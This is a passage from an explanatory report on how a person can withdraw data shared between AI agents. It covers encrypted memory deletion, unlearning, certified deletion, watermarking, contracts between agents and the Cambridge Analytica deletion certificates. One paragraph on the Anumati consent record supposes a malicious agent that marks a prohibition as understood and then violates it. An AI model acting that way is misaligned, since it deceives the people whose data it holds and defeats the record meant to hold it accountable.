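Anyone with these pieces can compute the other seven leaves but not leaf 101, because nobody can reverse the hash. Linera's tree has 32 levels, so each deletion adds at most 32 small pieces, a little over a kilobyte in total. The software can later clear the accumulated pieces by re-encrypting the remaining data under a new master key.

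Embeddings need the same protection, since an attacker can often reconstruct text from them. Linera encrypts them in batches. The key to each batch depends on the keys of all the memories in it, so deleting any one of those memories makes old copies of the batch unreadable.

To test the scheme, Ameur and colleagues planted 71 secrets in ten long conversations and used an open model with 7 billion parameters to write the memories. They then deleted the messages containing the secrets and simulated an attacker who had every file and all the current keys.

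| Method of deletion | Secrets recovered, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 |
| A separate key for each record | 67 |
| Linera, with the three most similar items as parents | 13 |
| Linera, with everything in the context as parents | 0 |

Separate keys did badly because destroying a message's key doesn't affect the model's own copies, which have different keys. The row with 13 shows the risk of having the software guess which items a summary came from. It sometimes guesses wrong, which leaves the topic of the secret readable.

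### The cost of erasing every descendant

Counting everything in the context as a parent destroys many innocent memories, such as Ben's notes on the other applicants. Let *f* be the number of messages behind a memory, directly or through earlier summaries, and suppose that users delete each message with probability *p*. The memory survives only if nobody deletes any of the *f* messages:

```
chance of survival  =  (1 − p)ᶠ

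p = 1%,  f = 4:      0.99⁴    =  0.961     about 4% of memories lost
p = 1%,  f = 130:    0.99¹³⁰  =  0.271     about 73% of memories lost
```

The two values of *f* correspond to real ways of writing memory. A model that extracts facts from four messages at a time has an *f* of about 4. If a model summarises whole sessions and reads older summaries as it does so, its *f* easily exceeds 100.

The formula matched the measurements closely for short windows, where deleting 1% of the messages destroyed 3.8% of the memories. For a writer with an average *f* of 126, it predicts a loss of 72%, but Ameur and colleagues measured 64%. Much of the gap arises because *f* varies between memories, and those that depend on few messages survive more often than the formula predicts from the average. Applying the formula to each memory's own *f* gives 67%.

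This would matter to Ben even if only Ana ever withdrew permission. In the first run, with the small model and whole-session summaries, deleting one message destroyed an average of 58 of the roughly 190 memories per conversation. mem0's standard settings are no better, because they give the model the last ten messages each time. With Linera added, only three of 130 memories remained after a round of deletions.

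The software can reduce the loss in two ways. The first is to have the model rewrite the lost memories from the remaining messages. In the ten conversations, deleting 1% of the messages cut the agent's score from 27.8 to 13.8 on questions it should still have been able to answer. Rewriting the memories brought the score back to 27.9 and took 19 minutes. The second is to use short windows from the start. An agent that did so scored 31.8 before any deletion and 30.7 afterwards. It was the better agent even before the deletion, at least with these small models, so Ben would have little reason to object to a memory built this way.

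### What Linera leaves out

Ameur and colleagues prove that their scheme is secure within explicit limits. It can't delete anything copied out of the system before the request, such as the photograph in the landlord's mailbox or the £900 figure Ben wrote on paper. It protects against a thief only if the thief obtains the keys after the deletion. If Ben runs the software himself and doesn't want to delete the data, he could save the master key on Monday and read everything on Friday. A careless provider could cause the same failure by backing up old master keys with the data.

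The software also has to track everything that enters the model's context. If Ben's agent has a tool that reads the memory files directly, the records it writes from them won't list the right parents. The attacker can still see which records descend from which, so he can learn that somebody deleted a message with five descendants, but not what it contained. Ameur and colleagues used models with at most 7 billion parameters. More capable models may copy secrets more or less often, which would change how badly ordinary deletion fails but not Linera's guarantee.

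Linera doesn't solve the problem that Zhang and colleagues measured, either. The proof assumes that incoming messages are independent, so that a message about hospital appointments reveals nothing about a diagnosis. That assumption is false in Ana's case. If she sent the appointments in a separate message and Ben deletes only the diagnosis, the agent can still read the appointments and infer the diagnosis again. Ben has to delete both messages, which requires somebody to notice that they are related.

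In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey with a pool of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain that such gaps are hard to close because an attacker needs only one route that works, while a repair has to deal with every place the old information could come back from. They found little evidence so far on repairing records derived from bad or withdrawn ones.

### Data that has reached a model's weights

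Ohrimenko explains that an agent's messages normally stay in storage separate from the model and enter it only as context. Ana's diagnosis can affect the model's weights only if Ben's provider later trains on his conversations. If his provider allows it, Ben can reduce that risk by opting out of training before the talks begin.

Once a model has been trained on the data, neither Linera nor a delete button helps. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training data from a model. Retraining the model without the data is dependable, but far too expensive to do for one flat hunter. Cheaper methods adjust the existing weights so that the model stops producing the fact. The adjusted model can pass a test on some questions and still reveal the fact in response to others, and Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the consequences of an edited fact persisted after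 the edit. Jarin and colleagues quote draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, which acknowledges that erasure may be impossible without retraining or deleting the model.

*Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026), another survey, recommends checking a withdrawal separately in each place where the data may be, and comparing the agent with one that never received it. The weights may still hold the diagnosis after it is deleted from memory, and a model that has unlearned it will repeat it if a summary puts it back into the context.

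### Recording whose data it is

In all these tests, users asked their own agents to forget something from their own conversations. Ana isn't a user of Ben's agent, so his software has to identify which of its records are hers.

*MAP-Graph* (2026), a design for memory that several agents share, comes close to recording this. Each entry lists its content, its owner, who may see it and which earlier entries it came from, since the text alone can't show whether somebody has revoked one of those earlier entries. But the owner is an agent, so an entry about Ana's illness would belong to Ben's agent, which wrote it. The software also needs fields for the person whose data it is and the permission that covers it. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) argues that a genuine record of a conversation doesn't entitle an agent to pass on what somebody else said in it.

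Linera would make this bookkeeping easier. The software would have to label only the messages from Ana's agent, because anything derived from them depends on the same keys. Honoring her withdrawal would then mean destroying a short list of tags. Ana's agent can help by sending each item separately. If one message contained both her diagnosis and her rent ceiling, Ben couldn't delete only the diagnosis.

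Labelling messages by sender misses what other people say about Ana. When the landlord writes to ask whether the applicant with the illness is still interested, the agent stores his email as a new message with no link to Ana's. To catch it, the software would have to label messages by the people they concern, using a language model that will sometimes be wrong.

Ben may want to approve each deletion himself if his agent summarises whole sessions, because one withdrawn permission could erase much of his search. If the agent kept each applicant in a separate short window, he would lose little by letting it comply at once.

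## Finding out whether a copy was kept

Suppose Ben tells Ana that his agent has destroyed her diagnosis and everything derived from it, and she wants to check. The third premise of the argument against revocation is that no outsider can establish that no copy remains. A short proof shows that this premise is true for ordinary data.

Ana can question Ben's agent, inspect its files or demand a signed report, but none of these will reveal a copy that Ben keeps elsewhere. If he copies the diagnosis to a memory stick and then deletes it from his agent exactly as an honest Ben would, the agent is identical to the honest Ben's and responds identically to every test. A stricter test helps only if it covers the place where Ben keeps the stick. Tests can still catch a careless receiver, as audits of assistants' memories have done.

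The proof relies on Ben having storage that Ana can't see and on her data being possible to copy. Cryptographers have found an exception to each condition.

### When the device has no room for a copy

In 2010 Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, considered small sensors of the kind that monitor water and power networks. The owner wants to be certain that no malicious program remains on a sensor, and knows exactly how much memory it has. The method is to fill all of it:

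1. The owner's computer sends the sensor as many random bits as its memory can hold.
2. The sensor writes them over everything it has stored. Random bits can't be compressed, so there is no room left for anything else.
3. The sensor proves that it holds all of them, in the simplest version by sending them all back.

To save time, the sensor can return a short fingerprint of the bits instead. An ordinary hash would be unsafe, because a cheating sensor could compute it as the bits arrived and throw each one away. Perito and Tsudik use a fingerprint that requires a key, which they send as the last part of the random stream. The sensor can't start computing the fingerprint until the key arrives, so it has to store the rest of the stream. On a sensor with 644 KB of memory, sending the bits took about 59 seconds, and computing the fastest fingerprint took another 28.

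They also suggest checking only a sample of the memory. If the memory has 5,120 blocks of 128 bytes each, checking 512 of them would catch a sensor that had held back 1% of its memory about 99.4% of the time. (The paper prints 99.94%, but its formula gives the lower figure.) This wouldn't work for Ana, because her diagnosis fits in a single block, which the sample would miss nine times out of ten.

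The proof holds only if nobody has modified the hardware and the sensor gets no outside help during the test. A sensor doesn't need to erase anything if it can send the random bits to a laptop that computes the answer. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents protocols that resist this by timing a series of quick exchanges, so that an answer from a distant device would arrive too late.

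Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, ran seven erasure protocols on three devices, the largest with 440 KB of memory. All were feasible, though slow devices needed several seconds. Bursuc and colleagues proved some protocols secure against an accomplice, but those protocols guarantee erasure of only part of the memory. In one example, the guarantee covers 90% of an 8 KB device's memory. The remaining memory, about 800 bytes, could hold Ana's diagnosis, rent ceiling and door code.

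Ben's agent meets none of these conditions. It runs on servers whose storage can grow on request, and it is always connected to other computers. The test would also erase everything else his agent has stored. The method suits a small device with one job, such as an electronic lock.

### When the data can't be copied

*Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) compares encryption to giving someone a locked safe without the key. If Ana gives Ben the safe and he returns it, she knows he can never read what was inside, even if he later finds the key. Ben could return ordinary digital data and still keep a perfect copy, but quantum physics prevents this when the encrypted data is stored in a quantum state.

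A photon, a single particle of light, can carry a bit in either of two ways, which can be called straight and diagonal. Someone who measures it in the way the sender prepared it gets the right bit. Someone who measures it in the other way gets a random bit and destroys the original. Nobody can reliably copy a photon without knowing how the sender prepared it. Certified deletion uses these facts as follows:

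1. Ana's agent prepares a long row of photons with random bits, some straight and some diagonal. The list of which is which is part of the key.
2. It turns the straight bits into a mask, hides the diagnosis behind the mask, and sends Ben's agent the photons and the masked diagnosis.
3. If Ana is happy for Ben's agent to read the diagnosis, she sends the key. The agent measures the straight photons correctly and removes the mask.
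4. If she withdraws first, Ben's agent measures every photon diagonally and sends her the results.
5. Ana's agent checks the results for the diagonal photons against its own record. If they match, they are her certificate of deletion.

In symbols:

```
masked diagnosis  =  diagnosis ⊕ H(straight bits) ⊕ u
```

Here ⊕ is bitwise XOR, H is a hash that makes partial knowledge of the straight bits useless, and *u* is a random string in the key.

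The diagonal measurements in step 4 destroy the straight bits, so Ben couldn't remove the mask even if he got the key the next day. He can't save the straight bits and still pass, because he doesn't know which photons carry them. If he measures every photon straight, he has to guess the diagonal bits. With 20 diagonal photons and no errors allowed, he would pass about once in a million attempts. A real system has to allow some errors for noise and uses more photons to compensate.

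This method fails once Ben's agent has the key, because the agent then knows which photons are which. It can measure the straight ones to read the diagnosis and the diagonal ones to produce a perfect certificate. Broadbent and Islam's guarantee applies only if the agent issues the certificate before the key is revealed. *Enhanced Security of Public Key Encryption with Certified Deletion* (2025) describes the same weakness in versions where the receiver has his own decryption key and so can read the secret and still certify its deletion.

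Certified deletion therefore helps Ana in the same situation as withholding the key does, when she withdraws before the first release. It also protects her if the key leaks later, and stronger versions protect her if somebody breaks the cipher after the deletion. Researchers have extended the technique to fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data it can't read. Ben's agent might therefore do some work before the deletion, and Ana would then unlock only the answer.

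Theorists removed two practical obstacles in the autumn of 2026, one of which was the number of quantum bits required. Earlier schemes that met the usual definition of security needed roughly a hundred quantum bits for each bit of the message, or about a billion for a one-megabyte photograph. Chung, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* that slightly more than one per bit is enough for long messages, or a little over eight million for the photograph.

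The other obstacle was that Ana would need quantum equipment. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (Kalai and Raizes, 2026) shows how she could set up the quantum data on Ben's server with ordinary messages. She could then check, without destroying the data, that nobody had stolen it, or retrieve it and delete it from the server in one step. But the messages determine the quantum data, and nobody can force the server to erase them. Her protection after deletion therefore depends on a mathematical problem staying hard, an assumption the strongest versions of certified deletion don't need.

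Experiments are far behind the theory. Hufnagel, Broadbent and Karimi (2023) carried out the first experiment on certified deletion in *High-Dimensional Quantum Certified Deletion*. Their error rate was 0.96%, well under the basic scheme's limit of 11%. They could not store the photons, so the receiver had to read or delete each one as it arrived. They suggest that a sender could transmit a software licence repeatedly, and the receiver would prove each time that he had deleted it, until he wanted to use it.

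Storage is improving slowly. Mamann, Nieddu and colleagues reported the first cryptographic protocol with a storage step, for a form of unforgeable money, in *Quantum cryptography integrating an optical quantum memory* (2025). They held light in a cloud of cold caesium atoms for a millionth of a second, and calculated that their setup would stay secure for up to six millionths. If Ana took twenty minutes to change her mind, she would need storage that lasted 200 million times that limit.

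### What an honest receiver should aim for

An honest Ben has a different problem, which is to know when he has deleted enough. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, give a precise answer, which they call deletion compliance. They compare a real world, in which Ana sends her data and later asks for its deletion, with an ideal world, in which she never sends anything. Ben's agent complies if the two worlds end up the same, or very nearly:

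```
real world, after deletion:    (agent's memory, agent's messages to others)

≈
ideal world, without Ana:      (agent's memory, agent's messages to others)
```

This requirement is much stricter than deleting a file. Deleting a file can leave a gap between two others, revealing that it existed and even how large it was. Derived copies must also be deleted, which Garg and colleagues regard as going further than the GDPR. The requirement also rules out Ben's agent having told the landlord about Ana, since in the ideal world it would have had nothing to tell. Garg and colleagues describe a looser version for receivers who share data but make reasonable efforts to pass deletion requests on.

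Of the four degrees of revocation, this comes closest to removal of influence. Ben's agent fails if it raised the advertised rent because of Ana's ceiling, since in the ideal world the advertised rent would still have been £800.

Garg and colleagues assume that the data holder is honest, follows its own deletion procedure, and keeps track of where each person's data went. They say they aren't offering a way to prove deletion to the user, because a malicious holder could always make secret copies. An engineer at Ben's provider could use the definition to find faults in a design, but Ana couldn't use it to check whether Ben kept a copy.

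Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, object that the definition combines deletion with privacy, so a system in which information flows between users fails it however thoroughly the system deletes data. Their alternative drops the privacy requirement, and a holder can meet it with storage whose layout doesn't reveal the order of past operations. This definition seems fairer to an agent whose job includes talking to a landlord, though it protects Ana less.

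### Receipts and logs

A provider can give Ana a deletion receipt, a signed statement such as "We deleted records 17 to 21 on 5 March at 14:02". The signature proves who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the provider deleted those records or that it held no others. In the Cambridge Analytica case, Facebook accepted certificates of deletion that turned out to be false.

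The receipt is still worth having because it commits the provider to a claim that later evidence can disprove. If Ana's photograph turns up in June, the provider can't say it overlooked her request. A useful receipt would list the systems searched, the date when the last backup expires, and everyone the provider has told about the withdrawal. If it identifies the diagnosis by a hash, the hashed text should include a random string, as in selective disclosure.

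An audit log records events in order. If each entry includes a hash of the one before, nobody can change an old entry without changing all the later ones, and Ana can detect the change if she has kept a copy of a recent hash. If that hash still matches, she knows that the provider hasn't altered the entries before it, but not that the log includes every event. Attestation could show which program wrote the log, but not what happened outside that program.

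### Marking each copy

Ana may have more success looking for misuse than for copies. A sender can give every receiver a slightly different version of the data, so that a leaked version points to the person who had it. Suppose Ana decides to rent a whole flat with other people, and her agent approaches five flat-seekers with five different rent ceilings:

| Flat-seeker | Ceiling Ana's agent gave |
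|---|---|
| Carla | £891 |
| Dev | £894 |
| Ed | £897 |
| Fay | £903 |
| Gus | £906 |

The talks fail and she withdraws permission. Two weeks later a letting agent she has never dealt with asks her for exactly £897 a month. Ed is the obvious suspect, but how strong is the evidence? Assume that there was a 1% chance beforehand that Ed would pass the figure to this letting agent, who would then ask for exactly that sum half the time. Assume also that one letting agent in 500 would ask for £897 by coincidence:

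```
Ed leaked, and the figure matches:       1%  × 1/2    =  0.50%
Ed didn't leak, and the figure matches:  99% × 1/500  ≈  0.20%

chance that Ed leaked  =  0.50 / (0.50 + 0.20)  ≈  71%
```

The match is enough for Ana to stop dealing with Ed, but hardly enough to accuse him in public. It is evidence mainly because the figure is unusual. If she had told everyone £900, a match would mean little, because letting agents often use round numbers and all five people would be under suspicion.

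The method fails if anyone rounds the figure. Ed's agent might save a note that Ana "would pay about £900", and so might the other four. A language model can accidentally remove the mark when it summarises or paraphrases a message. Wider gaps between the figures would survive rounding, but ceilings of £800 and £1,000 would mislead the flat-seekers about what Ana can afford.

Receivers can also combine their versions. If Carla and Fay pass on the average of their figures, the letting agent hears £897 and Ana wrongly blames Ed. *Tracing Traitors* (Chor, Fiat and Naor, 1994) addresses this kind of collusion in pay television, where subscribers can pool their keys to build a pirate decoder and the broadcaster wants to identify them.

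In a simplified version of their scheme, the broadcaster makes 20 sets of ten keys and gives each subscriber one random key from every set. A decoder needs one key from each set to work. If two subscribers build a pirate decoder together, at least ten of its keys must come from one of them. An innocent subscriber would match only about two of the decoder's keys by chance, and would match ten or more less than once in 100,000 cases. Unlike rents, keys can't be averaged to make a new one that works. The broadcaster must choose in advance how many traitors working together the scheme should withstand.

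Ana's rent ceiling has room for only one mark. A long letter has room for more, since choosing between two synonyms in 20 places gives about a million versions, but a paraphrase can replace all 20 words without losing any facts. Her photograph could carry a hidden watermark, though the recording industry's experience suggests that a determined receiver could remove it.

True facts are harder still to mark. Ana has only one diagnosis, so she can't vary it for each person she tells. She could add a harmless false detail, such as a different month of diagnosis for each person, but that detail is lost if someone repeats only the name of the illness. Contact details work better because each version can be both different and true. If she gives every flat-seeker a separate email address that forwards to her, a stranger's message to Ed's address shows that the address came from Ed's copy.

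Even a perfect match shows only which copy the figure came from, not who leaked it. Someone may have broken into Ed's provider, or Ana's own agent, which knows all five figures, may have leaked one. Marks also can't detect private use. If Ed keeps Ana's ceiling and uses it only to decide what to offer the next flat-seeker, no marked copy ever appears.

Bonatti and colleagues included watermarks in their model of an illegal data market and found the benefit limited. An inspector can use a watermark to identify who leaked a copy, but watermarks don't make the inspector more likely to find one. By the paper's formula, perfect watermarks can at most double the deterrent if the fines for leaking and for receiving data are equal. The deterrent therefore stays weak if the risk of punishment was tiny without watermarks.

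### Accountability instead of prevention

Weitzner, Abelson and colleagues argued in *Information Accountability* (2008) that society should rely less on secrecy and more on holding people responsible for how they use information. They imagined a mother who reads online about her child's chronic illness, applies for a job and is turned down. She suspects that the employer found traces of her reading and feared the medical costs. Hiding every trace would be impractical, and the employer could infer the illness from those that remained. Weitzner and colleagues preferred rules about which information an employer may use, and records that show whether it obeyed them.

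"Information Accountability" (Weitzner et al., 2008) uses American credit reporting as its model. Credit agencies may collect a great deal about people, but the law limits what others may use it for and lets people see and correct their files. For computers, the paper proposes logs of how data is used, rules that software can interpret, and programs that check the logs against the rules.

This approach suits Ana in one respect, since it matters only whether anyone used her diagnosis against her, not whether Ben still has it. It also covers conclusions that an agent drew from other records, which deletion handles badly. But someone has to be able to examine the decision. Ben's agent could log which memories it retrieved before rejecting an applicant, while a landlord who doesn't reply leaves nothing to inspect.

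Penalties after the fact also assume that the people responsible know what their firm does with data, since a fine can't deter a practice they don't know about. Diamantis, Nithyanand and Sun (2026) argue in *Information About Data* that firms often don't have this knowledge in one place. Separate departments each know about their own data, and nobody may have written it down in a form the rest of the firm can understand. The team that runs an agent's memory might delete Ana's record in good faith without knowing that another team keeps the conversation in its abuse logs.

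Diamantis and colleagues propose a remedy based on financial regulation. Companies that have to publish accounts learn about their own finances while preparing them. Existing privacy notices don't have this effect, because they lack detail, nobody signs them and no authority receives them. A detailed disclosure, signed by a named person and filed with the state, would force a firm to find out where its data goes. A law requiring this could cover Ben's provider, but would be unlikely to cover Ben himself, who is an individual looking for a flatmate.

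## Contracts between users whose agents exchange data

Ana can get a promise from Ben himself before her agent discloses anything. Contracts are useful for exchanges like theirs, in which one side has to go first. *Contracting for Personal Data* (Davis and Marotta-Wurgler, 2019) gives the example of a firm that sells its customer list on condition that only the buyer uses it. The seller has to hand over the names before she knows whether the buyer will keep his word, and she risks less if a court would hold him to it.

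Ben's duty under a contract would continue after the disclosure, whereas withholding a key protects Ana only until she releases it. They could also agree beforehand on what he owes her if he breaks his promise. The contract's wording would be evidence of which degree of revocation he accepted, so he couldn't say later that he took "delete" to mean only the entry on his memory page.

Ben's promise to delete Ana's diagnosis on request has to come before her agent sends it. In England and the United States, a promise generally binds only if the other side gives something in return, and Ana's disclosure can count. But if her agent sends the diagnosis on Monday and Ben makes the promise on Tuesday, a court may find that she gave him nothing in return.

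### What Ben's agent would have had to accept

Companies that share secrets with each other usually sign a non-disclosure agreement, and most of its standard clauses need rewording for agents. A purpose clause typically lets the receiver use the information only to evaluate the proposed deal. A return-or-destroy clause applies when the talks end or the owner asks. Ben could return a digital file and still keep a copy, so only the duty to destroy helps Ana.

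Many agreements also require a named person to sign a certificate of destruction. Receivers usually ask for an exception for backups, because removing one file from a backup can be impractical. Without an end date, that exception could let Ben's provider keep the diagnosis permanently. Some agreements fix the damages in advance, which would help Ana because her loss is hard to prove. Davis and Marotta-Wurgler note that misuse of personal data often injures people's dignity and that courts have dismissed many such cases because the law didn't recognise the harm.

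In plain words, Ana's agent could have asked for these terms:

1. Ben and his agent will use Ana's data only to decide whether she rents the ground-floor room. They won't use it to set a price for anyone else.
2. They won't pass it on unless Ana approves and the recipient first accepts these terms from her.
3. Ana may withdraw permission at any time. Ben's agent will stop using the data within an hour of her message.
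4. Within 30 days of her message, Ben will delete the data and everything his agent wrote from it, including summaries, profile entries and embeddings.
5. Backups may hold copies for another 90 days. Nobody will use them, and if somebody restores one, Ben will delete the data again within a day.
6. Ben may keep one sealed copy of the messages in case of a legal dispute with Ana, until the time limit for a claim has passed.
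7. On day 30, Ben will send a signed statement that names the systems searched, everyone who received the data and the date the last backup expires.
8. Ben will pay Ana £2,000 if he breaks term 1 or 2, and £100 for each deadline he misses.

The second sentence of term 1 deals with the higher rent for the next applicant, which deleting the data wouldn't change. Term 6 is for a landlord who fears a discrimination complaint and wants to keep his evidence.

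Ben's agent should check his provider's retention rules before it accepts the contract. If the provider keeps its logs for a year, Ben will break term 4 even if he wants to comply.

### Can two agents bind their users?

If Ana's and Ben's agents agreed on these terms in a few seconds, neither user would read them, but in most of the United States that would not prevent a contract. Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* provides that two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of" what they did. The section is part of the state's version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that today's AI agents can probably bind their users under UETA. The act covers business, commercial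 and governmental dealings, so it is more likely to apply to renting out a room than to a favour between friends.

The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* is a template from the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, that countries can enact. The General Assembly passed a resolution on it in December 2024. Under the model law, nobody can dispute a contract solely because no person reviewed it. An automated system's actions count as those of the person who uses it, even if the result was unexpected.

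An optional article in UNCITRAL's text limits this. Suppose Ben told his agent only to find a flatmate, and it agreed that he would owe £40,000 for a late deletion. Ana can't rely on that term if Ben could not reasonably have expected it and her side should have known that. Her agent therefore gains little by adding harsh terms that Ben's agent carelessly accepts.

Despite the name, an AI agent is probably not an agent in the legal sense, meaning a person who acts for another and owes them loyalty. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, endorses the legal scholar Deborah DeMott's view that it is a tool of whoever uses it. DeMott suggests that outsiders such as Ana might still be helped by apparent authority, a doctrine that binds a person who has given others reason to believe that somebody acts for him. Mik doubts that the doctrine would work well between two AI agents, and says it may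 be unnecessary because a person is responsible for his own tools anyway. Delaware has proposed a new kind of corporate entity for autonomous agents, according to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026), but for now Ben himself has to make the promise.

Whether Ben made the agreement depends on what he delegated to his agent. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* examines when a person's earlier instructions and the agent's later conduct together amount to assent. The British law firm Cripps points out in *Artificial acceptance* (2026) that a seller's terms bind an online buyer only if the seller sufficiently drew the buyer's attention to them beforehand. Ana would be safer if Ben's agent showed him a short summary that included the £2,000 and waited for his approval.

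Courts have decided little on this. In August 2026 a US appeals court ruled in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a dispute over an AI agent that used customers' accounts. According to Ballard Spahr (2026), the ruling makes claims under computer-access law harder to sustain in such cases but leaves contract claims possible.

*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (European Law Institute, 2025) announced model rules for consumer contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides clauses that businesses can use without new legislation. The clauses let two companies specify which systems may act for them and agree not to contest a deal merely because no human supervised it. Ana and Ben could write similar terms, though the draft isn't meant for private individuals.

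Ana would also have to prove what the agents agreed to. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* notes that agents may leave a partial record of a deal or none, whereas people leave messages, drafts and signed copies. The association launched the protocol in June 2026 with the company Integra Ledger and others to try to fill this gap for purchases. According to PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026), the software records the terms a merchant offered and the agent accepted, and holds expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them.

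According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the Model Context Protocol doesn't address legal authority or consent and has no ready mechanism for revocation across a chain of agents.

### Terms that software can read

Ana's agent can't negotiate eight clauses with every landlord in town. A standard set that both sides' software already recognised would make that unnecessary. The engineering association IEEE (2026) published a standard for this in January, IEEE 7012, also known as MyTerms. It reverses the usual arrangement, in which a website writes the terms and the visitor clicks "accept". The individual picks one or more agreements from a public list maintained by a neutral organisation, and the service accepts one or declines. Both sides sign electronically and keep matching records. IEEE compares the list to Creative Commons licences, which let artists choose the uses they allow.

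MyTerms covers agreements between individuals and service providers. Ana could offer terms to the company that runs Ben's agent, but the standard doesn't cover Ben himself, a private person with a spare room. The standard also leaves out negotiation over the wording. Curtis (2026) has drafted technical rules for hosting, negotiating, signing and auditing such agreements in *MyTerms Contract Negotiation Protocol (MCNP)*. Use of MyTerms was still at an early stage in May, when the announcement for CPDP's workshop *IEEE 7012/ MyTerms in Practice* invited potential deployers to come forward.

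Kadaboina (2026), in *Anumati*, proposes a consent record designed for agents. He had once built a system that proved exactly which version of a company's terms each customer had accepted. The median customer spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen, so the records proved acceptance and nothing more. An agent can read every clause, and he wants it to leave evidence that it did. For Ana it would work like this:

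1. Her agent publishes its terms as a numbered list of permissions, prohibitions and duties.
2. Ben's agent has to respond to each clause, stating whether it understood the clause and whether it disputes it. Her agent refuses any request that falls under a disputed clause.
3. Before each request, Ben's agent records which clause it checked, what it decided and why.
4. If Ana changes her terms, the old consent lapses, and Ben's agent can request nothing more until it has responded to the new version.

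In Kadaboina's demonstration, a marketing agent accepted three prohibitions from a data-analysis agent. The check then stopped the marketing agent from requesting an analysis for behavioural profiling but allowed it to request a statistical analysis.

The fourth step gives Ana no further access. The system can only record promises about data that Ben's agent already has. Kadaboina assumes that agents fill in the records honestly and concedes that a malicious one could mark a prohibition as understood and then violate it. He argues that its owner would then be easier to sue, because the record shows that the agent knew the rule. Ana should still check the written reasons, because any that mention her illness are further derived copies, in a log that the design never erases.

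Organisations can avoid case-by-case agreement by signing common terms when they join a network, as they do in iSHARE, a European framework for sharing data between organisations. iSHARE's *Access & Usage Policies Enforcement* explains that every participant has signed the same accession agreement and terms of use, so a licence attached to the data binds any member that receives it, including one the sender has never dealt with. A member can report a violation to the network's governance body.

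In iSHARE, withdrawing a permission takes effect at the next check. The signed evidence of a permission can't be revoked once issued, so it expires soon, like a short-lived access token. If the companies that run people's agents joined a similar scheme, Ben's provider would have agreed to terms before the agents exchanged their first message. Ana would still need a right to enforce those terms herself, because she would have no contract with Ben's provider.

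### How large a loss would deter a selfish receiver?

Bonatti and colleagues' formula for penalties also works for contracts. The loss must exceed the gain divided by the chance of detection. If the data is worth €2,000 to a receiver who cares only about money, and he has a 5% chance of being caught, the loss must exceed €2,000 / 0.05, or €40,000.

Even that sum is too low if some receivers who are caught never pay. If Ana would win half the cases she detected and collect in half of those she won, the receiver's chance of paying falls to 1.25%, and the sum needed rises to €160,000.

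Without an agreed sum, a court would normally award only the loss Ana could prove. If she could prove €3,000, the receiver would expect cheating to cost him €150, far below his gain. Davis and Marotta-Wurgler similarly argue that a careless receiver who expects to pay for only one breach in ten has reason to spend only a tenth of the likely harm on prevention, so damages must exceed the actual loss to create the right incentive.

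Courts are reluctant to enforce such damages even when both sides agreed to them. American courts generally ask whether the sum is reasonable given the expected or actual loss. If the sum is far higher, they treat it as a penalty and refuse to enforce it. The €40,000 was calculated from the receiver's gain and the odds of detection, neither of which measures Ana's loss.

English law is somewhat more generous. Since 2015 its courts have enforced the sum unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in having the promise kept. That year the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge against a driver who had overstayed in a free car park. The operator had lost nothing, but it had a legitimate interest in deterring overstaying. Ana has a legitimate interest in deterring misuse of her diagnosis, but €40,000 is far more than £85, and a judge may well balk at making a private landlord pay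 that much for one forbidden note. In France and Germany the judge could reduce the sum instead of striking it out.

A reduction to €4,000 would deter this receiver only if he expected to be caught more than half the time. Ana may therefore do better to make detection more likely, for example by marking each copy, or to reduce his gain by disclosing less.

### When reputation does the work

Business partners often keep promises without a court having to enforce them. Suppose a relocation company sends a letting agency clients who bring it €20,000 a year in profit, and the agency expects this to continue for three years. If the agency misuses a client's data and the company stops sending clients when it finds out, the agency loses €60,000 in expected profit. At a 5% chance of detection, the expected loss is €3,000, which is more than a €2,000 gain from the misuse. A judge can't reduce this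 loss the way they could reduce a contractual penalty.

This fails when the relationship is about to end or never existed. Ben expects no further business from Ana. She could warn other flat hunters about him, but she might have to reveal her diagnosis to explain what he did. He could also return to the market with a new account and a new agent.

His provider has more at stake because it wants to keep millions of customers, but it may not fear one complaint from someone who isn't a customer. Reputation would protect Ana better if senders could report broken promises to a shared register without revealing the data, and if the provider's record carried over from one deal to the next.

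### Cambridge Analytica: a promise nobody checked

Facebook had far more power over those who received its users' data than Ana has over Ben, yet it relied on their word that they had deleted it. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, ran a personality quiz as a Facebook app, which about 270,000 people installed. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data about users' friends, so the quiz gathered data on up to 87 million people, by Facebook's later estimate. Kogan's company broke Facebook's developer rules by passing data to the group behind Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

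In December 2015 the *Guardian* reported that Ted Cruz's presidential campaign was using such data. Facebook removed the app and demanded that Kogan and everyone he had supplied delete the data and certify that they had done so. The certificates took a while to arrive:

| Date | Who told Facebook that the data was gone |
|---|---|
| January 2016 | Cambridge Analytica, in writing |
| June 2016 | Kogan, in a signed certificate |
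| August 2016 | Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee whose own company had received data |
| April 2017 | Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, in a signed certificate |

Wylie later said that he only had to tick a box, sign the form and send it back.

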